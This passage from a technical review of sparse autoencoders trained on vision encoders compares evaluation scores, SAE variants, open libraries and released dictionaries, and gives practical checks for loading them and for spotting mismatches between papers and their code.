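The best single match by $F_1$ is C, which is useless because it is on for every photograph. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of latents using fully-binary matching pursuit. This method first picks the latent with the highest $F_{0.5}$, here A, and removes photographs 1 to 3 from the target. It then adds B, the best match for the rest of the target. Together, A and B are on for photographs 1 to 7, with an $F_1$ of 0.92. The search stops when adding another latent no longer improves $F_1$, or after three latents.

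The final score is the average $F_1$ over all attributes, minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The subtraction is needed because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

A latent can match an attribute because it responds to something else that tends to appear with it. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street. After checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The edit score measures how often the matched latents switch on for an added attribute and off for a removed one. Its maximum is 2 for birds, where each edit adds one attribute and removes another, and 1 for scenes, where edits only remove objects.

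### Which variant and size did best

The table shows how the scores for the CLIP dictionaries changed with the number of latents.

| Variant | CUB match | CUB edits | COCO edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | follows the match | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | follows the match | best at 2,048, but low overall |
| TopK | best at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in the largest dictionaries |
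| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | roughly flat | falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, the match improved with dictionary size for every variant and then levelled off. No variant was best on every test. Among large dictionaries, TopK had the best match on CUB but a poor edit score. With DINOv2, JumpReLU had the highest match on CUB, and the Matryoshka edit score kept improving up to the largest dictionaries. All the CLIP dictionaries stayed well below a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings for each CUB attribute, so much of CLIP's attribute information was not captured in individual latents or small groups of them.

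JumpReLU is hard to compare with the rest because it used one fixed penalty instead of a fixed L0. Its sparsity may have changed with dictionary size.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but part of that preference follows from the matching score. With an L0 of 32 and $n$ latents, the average latent is on for a share $32/n$ of the images. The average CUB attribute appears in about 10% of photographs, and a latent is on that often when $n$ is about 310. With 4,096 latents, three average latents cover at most 2.3% of the images, so their $F_1$ for such an attribute cannot exceed 0.37 even if every image they cover has it. A typical COCO photograph shows about three of the 80 kinds of object, so the equivalent size is about 850 latents, which fits the later levelling-off on COCO. These averages do not fully explain the results, since some latents are on much more often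 than average and TopK peaked at 2,048 latents on CUB. But a user interested in rarer concepts may well need a larger dictionary than these tests suggest.

Reconstruction error on test images fell steadily as the dictionary grew on COCO, but on CUB it rose for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting. This is likely, because CUB has only about 6,000 training images with one CLS token each, which is fewer than two training examples per latent for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training may also contribute, since both affected variants use it and TopK does not. Comparing L0 on training and test images would show whether the threshold contributes.

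The small datasets may also have disabled the protection against dead latents. Klotz and colleagues followed the settings of Gao and colleagues. If these included the usual window of 10 million tokens before an inactive latent counts as dead, the auxiliary loss never started, because 50 passes over CUB provide only 300,000 tokens.

### Asking a language model to predict the activations

Labels exist for few collections, so Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models that needs none. Their autointerpretability score works as follows:

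1. Divide each image into a four-by-four grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, write a caption for each square.
2. Find the ten images where a latent is most active on average.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the latent represents.
4. Give the model captions from the other five images and from five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
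5. Compute the correlation between predicted and true activations.

The tests covered ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. The images came from CUB (5,794 photographs), a 100-class subset of ImageNet (about 200 photographs per class) and Caltech 101 (4,572 photographs). Every SAE had 12,288 latents. The table shows results averaged over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

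| Variant | L0 | FVU | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6,150 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 2,440 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The three variants reconstruct about equally well but differ greatly in how predictable their latents are. The comparison does not rank the sparsity rules fairly, because the ReLU and TopK dictionaries are hardly sparse. Each input activation has only 384 or 768 dimensions, far fewer than the number of active latents. The researchers normalised the encoder scores over each batch, which centres them near zero, and used a weak L1 penalty, so about half the ReLU latents stayed active. For TopK, they chose to keep 20% of latents active.

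The score also covers only the 200 latents with the highest average activation, or 1.6% of each dictionary. These latents are probably more common than most, so rarer and more specific ones might score differently.

Shuffling the captions reduced the score from about 0.35 to −0.01 in one configuration, so the language model uses their content. In a user study, 21 people did the same task while looking at the images, and 16 gave usable answers. On 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

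This result is encouraging but limited, because the study covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water. Both people and the language model did better on water, so this difference could explain part of the correlation. The study also included no latents without a clear meaning, which are the most important ones for an interpretability score to identify.

### Why the scores disagree

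Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven scores across their 27 dictionaries. Only three of the 21 pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of these involved the autointerpretability or monosemanticity score. They conclude that no score computed without labels or human judgments is enough to verify interpretability.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scores themselves. The monosemanticity score uses the printed formula discussed in the section on Matryoshka dictionaries, which gives a score near zero to latents active on few images. It therefore favours common latents, and it ranks the three variants in the same order as their L0. The correct weighting might agree better with the language model.

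Another score, connectivity, is the share of latent pairs that are active together on at least one image. It was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 dictionaries, so it was unlikely to correlate with any other measure.

The coherence scores, which give the highest cosine similarity between any two atoms, are stranger. The ReLU dictionaries scored 0.2111 for all six combinations with SigLIP or the label-trained transformer, and 0.3146 for all three with DINOv2. Dictionaries trained on different photographs should not have scores that match to four decimals. Random atoms would give roughly these values, about 0.2 in 768 dimensions and 0.3 in 384. Either the ReLU atoms hardly moved from a shared random start, or the program measured the wrong matrix. In the first case, the encoder learned to reconstruct activations from thousands of random directions, which is possible when 6,150 latents are active. The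 three strong correlations all involve coherence or the atoms' distance from the data, so they may largely reflect this problem.

Klotz and colleagues applied several scores to trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Their matching and edit scores dropped clearly without training. But a score for how well the latents preserve which images are close to each other was higher for the untrained SAE, and the average monosemanticity score barely changed. Small differences in average monosemanticity between training methods are therefore weak evidence that one produces more interpretable latents.

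Agreement between runs may be more useful. On Choi and colleagues' artificial data, it correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms across methods and settings, with some exceptions. This correlation can't be checked on real encoders because their true atoms aren't known.

### Testing latents on people

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, with 377 participants after quality checks. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 38$ and an expansion factor of 10 on ImageNet patch tokens from six vision transformers. Participants saw images that strongly activated a latent, with heatmaps, then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image. In the table, 50 is chance level, and a latent is stable if a second run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it above 0.5.

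| Encoder | FVU | Stable latents | Click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ViT-B | 0.28 | 80% | 86.0 |
| Label-trained ViT-S | 0.29 | 65% | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 0.27 | 50% | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 0.18 | 51% | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 0.10 | 77% | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 0.20 | 84% | 71.0 |

The three encoders with the highest FVU had the highest click scores. Some of the differences in FVU may come from dominant directions that hide error, but low error did not guarantee latents that people could locate. Keeping only the stable latents changed each encoder's score by at most 3.3 points. Dead latents could not explain the differences in score either, since at most 2.5% were dead in any dictionary.

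The concentration of a latent's heatmaps was the best predictor of its click score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across encoders. Six encoders is a small sample, and a small active area gives people an obvious place to click. But concentration also predicted how well people's written descriptions fitted the images, so it may be a useful score for patch dictionaries. Colin and colleagues used the same recipe for every encoder, so they did not test whether a different sparsity rule would have helped.

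### Classification as a test of the variant

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) compared ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on CLS tokens from DINOv2 and CLIP and on the image embedding of a ResNet. A Gated SAE uses one set of encoder scores to select the active latents and another to set their strength. The sweep covered expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, seven L1 coefficients and seven values of $k$ from 4 to 256.

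The choice of autoencoder variant made little difference to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the latents using ImageNet and tested on new photographs, sketches, difficult images and artistic renditions. TopK did well at reconstructing images unlike the training data, so it is a reasonable choice if a dictionary must handle unfamiliar images.

Classifying images from SAE features instead of the original activations raised DINOv2's accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on difficult images but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic renditions. It lowered ResNet's accuracy on all five test sets.

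Classification is a weak test of interpretability because the classifier can combine thousands of latents, none of which needs a clear meaning. Olson and colleagues also found that classifiers could reach high accuracy with strongly penalized SAEs when they used the encoder scores from before the activation function. Those scores are only a linear map of the input, so the accuracy is not evidence about the sparse code.

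Their WordNet test evaluates single latents instead. Of 491,520 latents from all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 activated on more than 99% of the ImageNet classes in some WordNet group. Six of the same number of random directions met this threshold, and none of the encoder's 61,440 original units did. Training clearly helped, although these latents are only 0.1% of the total. The researchers did not repeat this test for each variant, so it provides no basis for choosing between TopK and ReLU.

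### Using labels to tune a dictionary

These results support using reconstruction error, L0 and dead latents to rule out failed runs, then using labels for the concepts the user cares about to choose among the remaining dictionaries. Someone studying birds could match latents to attributes on half the photographs and compute the score on the other half, to guard against chance matches among thousands of latents. Scoring an untrained SAE of the same size provides a control and takes little compute.

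Sweeping L0 and dictionary size together makes sense because both determine how often a latent is active. For TopK with 1,024 latents, Klotz and colleagues found the best overall results at $k = 16$ or 32, and matching got much worse above that. On CUB, this may be partly because a typical photograph has 32 attributes. COCO photographs have far fewer labels, but matching there also stayed good only up to $k = 32$, so the number of labels cannot fully explain the result.

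The main objection to annotations is that they cover few concepts. With three latents per object, the 80 COCO labels can match at most 240 latents, or about 6% of a dictionary of 4,096. The rest don't count towards the score, though they may include clear latents for lighting, camera angle or subjects that nobody labelled. Colin and colleagues similarly criticise tests that use a fixed list of concepts, because a latent can be easy to understand without matching any label. Labels can also be wrong or too narrow. One group of latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so it detected the colour but not the body part.

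Edited photographs have errors too. In a blind check, Klotz and colleagues rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed. Some attributes should have stayed the same after an edit, but the latents matched to them switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers call these rates low, but they are high enough that users should report them next to the edit score.

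Captions avoid a fixed list of concepts but lose visual information. Chiaburu and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe the textures, shapes and colours in squares 56 pixels wide, and the resulting explanations mostly used generic words. A latent that detects Italy or one dog breed could score badly because the captions never mention it. The researchers note that newer models could examine the images directly. Repeating the test that way on the same latents would show how many of the low scores came from the captions.

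## Open libraries, released dictionaries and their uses

Several groups have published the code and weights for the dictionaries described so far, so a user can run many of the checks above without training anything. In practice, the libraries differ mainly in how much they automate. Some run the encoder, collect its activations and train the SAE, while others start from a matrix of activations that the user has already collected.

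### Libraries for image encoders

Prisma has the most features of the open libraries. It attaches hooks (small functions that read or change activations while a model runs) to more than 75 image and video models. Besides SAEs, it trains two related kinds of dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, and a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once.

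In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a contributor to Prisma describes its other tools, including attention visualisation and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Sonia Joseph created Prisma, drawing on TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for language models. Prisma suits someone who wants to trace what a latent does inside the encoder.

OSU NLP Group describes *saev* as a framework more than a library because it works from activations saved on disk. The user first writes the activations to files called shards, then trains on them. Reading the shards back is the slow step, the group explains, and an SAE is small enough for one GPU to train many at once on the same data. For one layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, a sweep over nine settings would read about 7 TB as separate runs but 775 GB in parallel. A small web app then shows the top images for each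 latent. The repository also holds the complete code for several preprints, with logbooks of how their authors worked.

The Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete* library works with any encoder, including convolutional ones, because training can start from a plain matrix with one row per token. It offers SAEs and older methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation. Users write their own loss function. The introductory example uses only squared error, so anyone who copies it for a wide dictionary should consider adding a term to revive dead latents.

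The MSAE code of Zaigrajew and colleagues has a narrower purpose, training SAEs on CLIP's pooled embeddings. Each image gives a single vector, so the 2.9 million CC3M embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 take up only about 9 GB at four bytes per number. The code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* is also public and has separate model files for CLIP, DINO, SigLIP and LLaVA, along with a script for the Matryoshka experiment on iNaturalist.

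### General tools that vision researchers borrow

Two libraries written for language models also appear in vision work. Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens* (2024) trains SAEs, loads pretrained ones and produces pages for inspecting individual latents. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's *dictionary_learning* reads activations through the nnsight package and connects to SAEBench, a set of tests for language-model SAEs. SourcePulse's summary of the project lists a separate trainer for each of five sparsity rules.

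| Library | Encoders | What it trains | Source of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | more than 75 image and video models | ReLU and TopK SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | hooks in the running model |
| saev | vision transformers, including CLIP, DINOv2 and BioCLIP | SAEs | shards on disk |
| Overcomplete | any | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and archetypal SAEs; matrix factorisation | a matrix from the user |
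| MSAE code | CLIP | MSAE, with ReLU and TopK for comparison | image embeddings |
| SAELens | mainly language models | SAEs | the running model |
| dictionary_learning | mainly language models | ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs | nnsight |

Prisma and saev use the permissive MIT licence, according to *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023) and the saev documentation. Weights can have different licence terms from code. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released the CLIP-Scope dictionaries under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use that gives credit. ImageNet's licence allows only non-commercial use, and a library's licence does not settle whether that restriction applies to weights trained on the images.

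The libraries also change at different speeds. The saev command for saving activations changed completely between an older guide and the current documentation, and by July 2026 the repository appeared under a different organisation, Imageomics. Several of Prisma's dictionaries on Hugging Face were last updated between April and June 2025. The dictionary_learning developers warn that nnsight may introduce breaking changes. Anyone who publishes results should record the exact version of the code, because a later version may not run the same commands.

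### The released dictionaries

| Dictionary | Encoder | Layers and tokens | Latents | Sparsity rule | Training images | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma, more than 80 | CLIP ViT-B/32 (DataComp) and base DINO | all layers; all tokens, CLS only or patches only | 49,152 | ReLU with L1, or TopK | ImageNet | Hugging Face, Prisma-Multimodal |
| CLIP-Scope, 8 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | layers 2 to 22; all tokens | 65,536 | TopK, $k = 32$ | LAION-2B, 4.5 million | Hugging Face, through the clipscope package |
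| saev, CLIP example | CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | layer 11 of 12; patches | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 | ImageNet | Hugging Face, osunlp |
| PatchSAE | CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | layer 11 of 12; all tokens | 49,152 | ReLU with L1 | ImageNet | project's repository |
| MSAE | CLIP, including ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 to 24,576 for ViT-L/14 | nested TopK | CC3M, 2.9 million | Hugging Face |
| Daujotas, second | LAION-trained CLIP | image embedding | 81,920 | L0 about 60 | LAION-2B, 5 million | linked from Daujotas's write-up |

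Prisma also provides transcoders for every layer of CLIP. Its Hugging Face page listed 390 model repositories in September 2025, far more than the 80-plus dictionaries in the published suite, so finding the right one takes some care. The repository names contain most of the settings. For example, a name containing `vanilla-x64-layer-10-hook_mlp_out-l1-1e-05` belongs to a ReLU dictionary with an expansion factor of 64, trained on the MLP output of layer 10 with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. This dictionary describes what that MLP adds to the residual stream, so it will not work properly on the stream itself, even though both have 768 numbers per token.

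CLIP-Scope includes checkpoints saved about every 100 million training tokens, or roughly twelve per layer. Researchers could use them to study when a latent appears and whether it keeps its meaning.

Researchers have also trained dictionaries on newer encoders. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained theirs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), and Colin and colleagues used patch tokens from DINOv3. Ferrando and colleagues published the code for their work on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two open models for images and text. When no downloadable dictionary for these encoders matches the layer and tokens a user needs, a published recipe may be the practical starting point.

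### Loading a Prisma dictionary

The layer 9 dictionary described in *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* is a good example, because its model card gives enough numbers to test whether the setup is right. The steps are:

1. **Load the exact encoder.** The card names `laion/CLIP-ViT-B-32-DataComp.XL-s13B-b90K`. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 has the same layer sizes, so using it by mistake would cause no error message, but the atoms would have nothing to do with its activations.
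2. **Prepare the images in the encoder's own way.** The preprocessing supplied with those weights resizes each image to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colours. Other encoders may use different constants.
3. **Read from the right place.** The hook point is `hook_resid_post` at layer 9. Prisma counts from zero, so this is the residual stream after the tenth of twelve layers. The dictionary covers only the CLS token, so the user keeps the first of the 50 vectors and discards the patches.
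4. **Match the normalisation.** The card lists none, so unscaled activations are the natural first attempt.
5. **Measure L0 and the FVU on held-out images.** ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are suitable because training used a separate set. The card gives an L0 of 64 and an explained variance of 0.8555, which is an FVU of about 0.14.

L0 is almost useless as a check here because the dictionary is almost certainly a TopK dictionary with $k = 64$. Its card lists an L1 loss of zero and an L0 of exactly 64, although it also lists an L1 coefficient of 0.3. A TopK dictionary activates about 64 latents for nearly any input, including activations from the wrong encoder. L0 is more informative for a ReLU dictionary, because activations on the wrong scale would usually change the number of active latents.

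The FVU is a much better test, and a user can learn how sensitive it is by deliberately loading OpenAI's encoder and comparing the two FVU values. A small difference from the value on the card may come from the new images or a different formula. An FVU near or above 1 means that part of the setup is wrong.

The card also allows a test of the scale. Dividing the squared error by the FVU gives the variance of the activations used in training:

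$$\frac{0.0011}{1 - 0.8555} \approx 0.0076.$$

If the reported error is an average over the 768 coordinates, the user's own CLS activations should have an average variance of about 0.0076 per coordinate. A very different value would suggest missing normalisation or the wrong layer.

Finally, the user can count how often each latent activates. The average log frequency on the card is −3.31, so a typical latent is active on about one image in 2,000, or 25 of the 50,000 validation images. The arithmetic mean is higher, at 65 images, because a few common latents raise it.

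Good results on ImageNet do not guarantee good results on other images. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on ImageNet but wanted to study icons, so they repeated their check there too. The CLIP transcoders explained 92% of the variance on average. When the team replaced all twelve MLPs with transcoders at once, CLIP's top prediction stayed the same for 90.2% of images, and its accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. This is stronger evidence than the FVU of a single layer, because errors could have built up across the network.

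### Differences between releases

Loading a saev dictionary involves similar steps but different risks. The example in OSU NLP Group's *Inference* reads layer index 10 of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 (the eleventh layer, since indices start at zero) and drops the CLS token. But the current quick-start guide saves layer index 11, the last layer. Someone who follows the guide to prepare activations for the released dictionary would train or test on the wrong layer without any warning.

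The inference example also defines some variables under one name and refers to them by another, which stops the program with an error. A mistake in scaling would be harder to notice. Stevens and colleagues normalised their activations before training, but the example passes unscaled ones to the SAE. The loaded model may do the scaling itself, or the released weights may not need it. Without a published FVU for comparison, the best test is to run the SAE on both scaled and unscaled activations and see which it reconstructs better.

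CLIP-Scope uses batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The published scores confirm this, because dividing each layer's squared error by its FVU gives a total variance of about 950 to 1,130, close to the 1,024 expected from 1,024 normalised coordinates. The reported errors therefore apply to normalised activations and will differ from errors measured on the original scale. The SAE should also use the averages stored during training. Otherwise, an image's latents could depend on the other images in the batch.

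CLIP-Scope's explained variance also needs careful reading, because its formula subtracts from each token the average of that token's own 1,024 values, whereas the standard formula subtracts the average activation over all tokens. For example, if an SAE always returns (10, 1), the average of the two tokens (10, 0) and (10, 2), its squared error is 1 for each token.

| Formula | Variance for (10, 0) | Variance for (10, 2) | Explained variance |
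|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| CLIP-Scope | 50 | 32 | 97% |

The second formula gives the SAE an excellent score even though the SAE has learned nothing about how the tokens differ. Batch normalisation removes most of this problem for CLIP-Scope because it makes every coordinate's average zero. The formula would be misleading on unnormalised activations with a large shared average, so it needs checking before use on another dictionary.

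### When the paper and the code disagree

The archetypal SAEs show the clearest mismatch between paper and code. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardised the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in Overcomplete or its example notebook.

The omission matters more in the notebook than in the library. Readers would expect the notebook, as a complete example, to follow the paper, while the library takes a matrix from the user and can reasonably leave preprocessing to them.

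Anyone who follows the paper has to add the missing step and save the averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$ with the dictionary. They are also needed for editing activations. If the SAE receives $\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)/s$, raising latent $i$ by an amount $c$ changes the original activation by

$$\Delta x = c\,(s \odot d_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Take the atom (0.6, 0.8) and standard deviations of 1 and 10. The correct change points along (0.6, 8), which is 33° away from the atom. A user who adds the atom directly would be testing a different direction from the one the latent represents.

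Brzozowski and Chung's own repository is a useful example. One notebook uses the original preprocessing, for direct comparison, and another adds centring. Unlike the original notebook, theirs also fixes the random seed before each run.

They also audited the code of Song and colleagues, who studied the stability of language-model SAEs. That code gives each run different starting weights but the same batches in the same order, whereas the archetypal runs shared their starting atoms. Both papers compare runs with different seeds, but the seeds change different things, which a reader might not realise without looking at the code.

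Readers can also use released code to answer smaller questions. For example, `metric.py` in the repository for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* is an obvious place to check whether the published scores are weighted averages or follow the printed formula.

### What other researchers have reused

Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released CLIP-Scope to spare others the "drudgery" of training SAEs, according to *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*. But in the documented examples, researchers mostly reuse code and train their own dictionaries.

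| Users | What they reused | What they trained |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | SAELens | 40 SAEs, one per layer of DINOv2 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | dictionary_learning | three SAEs on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3 |
| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | parts of Fry's code | eight SAEs on CLIP |
| Brzozowski and Chung | the archetypal example notebook | new SAEs for each test |

Much of this code has a common origin. Fry adapted the code for *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* from a program by Joseph Bloom, who also maintains SAELens. OSU NLP Group's *saev* started from Fry's code, according to an early description of the library, and CLIP-Scope also borrowed from it. An undetected bug in the shared parts could affect several projects, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between results from independently written programs.

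Olson and colleagues needed only a standard ReLU SAE, so a language-model library was enough once they had the CLS tokens. Ferrando and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 3's encoder and one layer of InternVL3's. InternVL3's encoder produces only 256 tokens per image, and its SAE took about three hours to train on one GPU, half as long as each Gemma 3 SAE. When training is this quick, it is often easier to train a dictionary for the exact layer of interest than to adapt a study to an existing dictionary.

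Most published use of Overcomplete comes from people close to the project. The library's documentation lists three papers built on it, and Thomas Fel, who wrote the library, is an author of all three. Brzozowski and Chung's tests are therefore valuable as outside use, even though they were meant to challenge one of those papers.

Prisma's tools have helped with at least one outside topic. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* used them to study adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that mislead a model. There is less evidence that people have reused Prisma's weights. The layer 9 dictionary had 14 downloads in the month before its card was saved, and download counts do not show what people did with the files.

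Ding and colleagues trained their own transcoders for CLIP, even though Prisma already offered transcoders for every layer of the same DataComp encoder. They were studying how CLIP recognises abstract ideas such as "angry" in icons through more concrete features such as fire and faces. They cite the Prisma team's work, and their transcoders had the same expansion factor of 64 and $k = 1{,}024$. They also studied the base DINOv2, while Prisma's suite covers the original DINO, so they would have needed some new training anyway.

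Training took about 80 GPU-hours for both encoders, or a little over three hours per layer, which is a modest amount of compute for control over the settings. The analysis took another 240 GPU-hours, so using existing weights would have saved at most a quarter of the total.

After retraining, a latent that earlier work labeled or tested may have no counterpart in the new dictionary. If two groups instead load the same weights, they can refer to the same latent by number and repeat each other's tests on it exactly.
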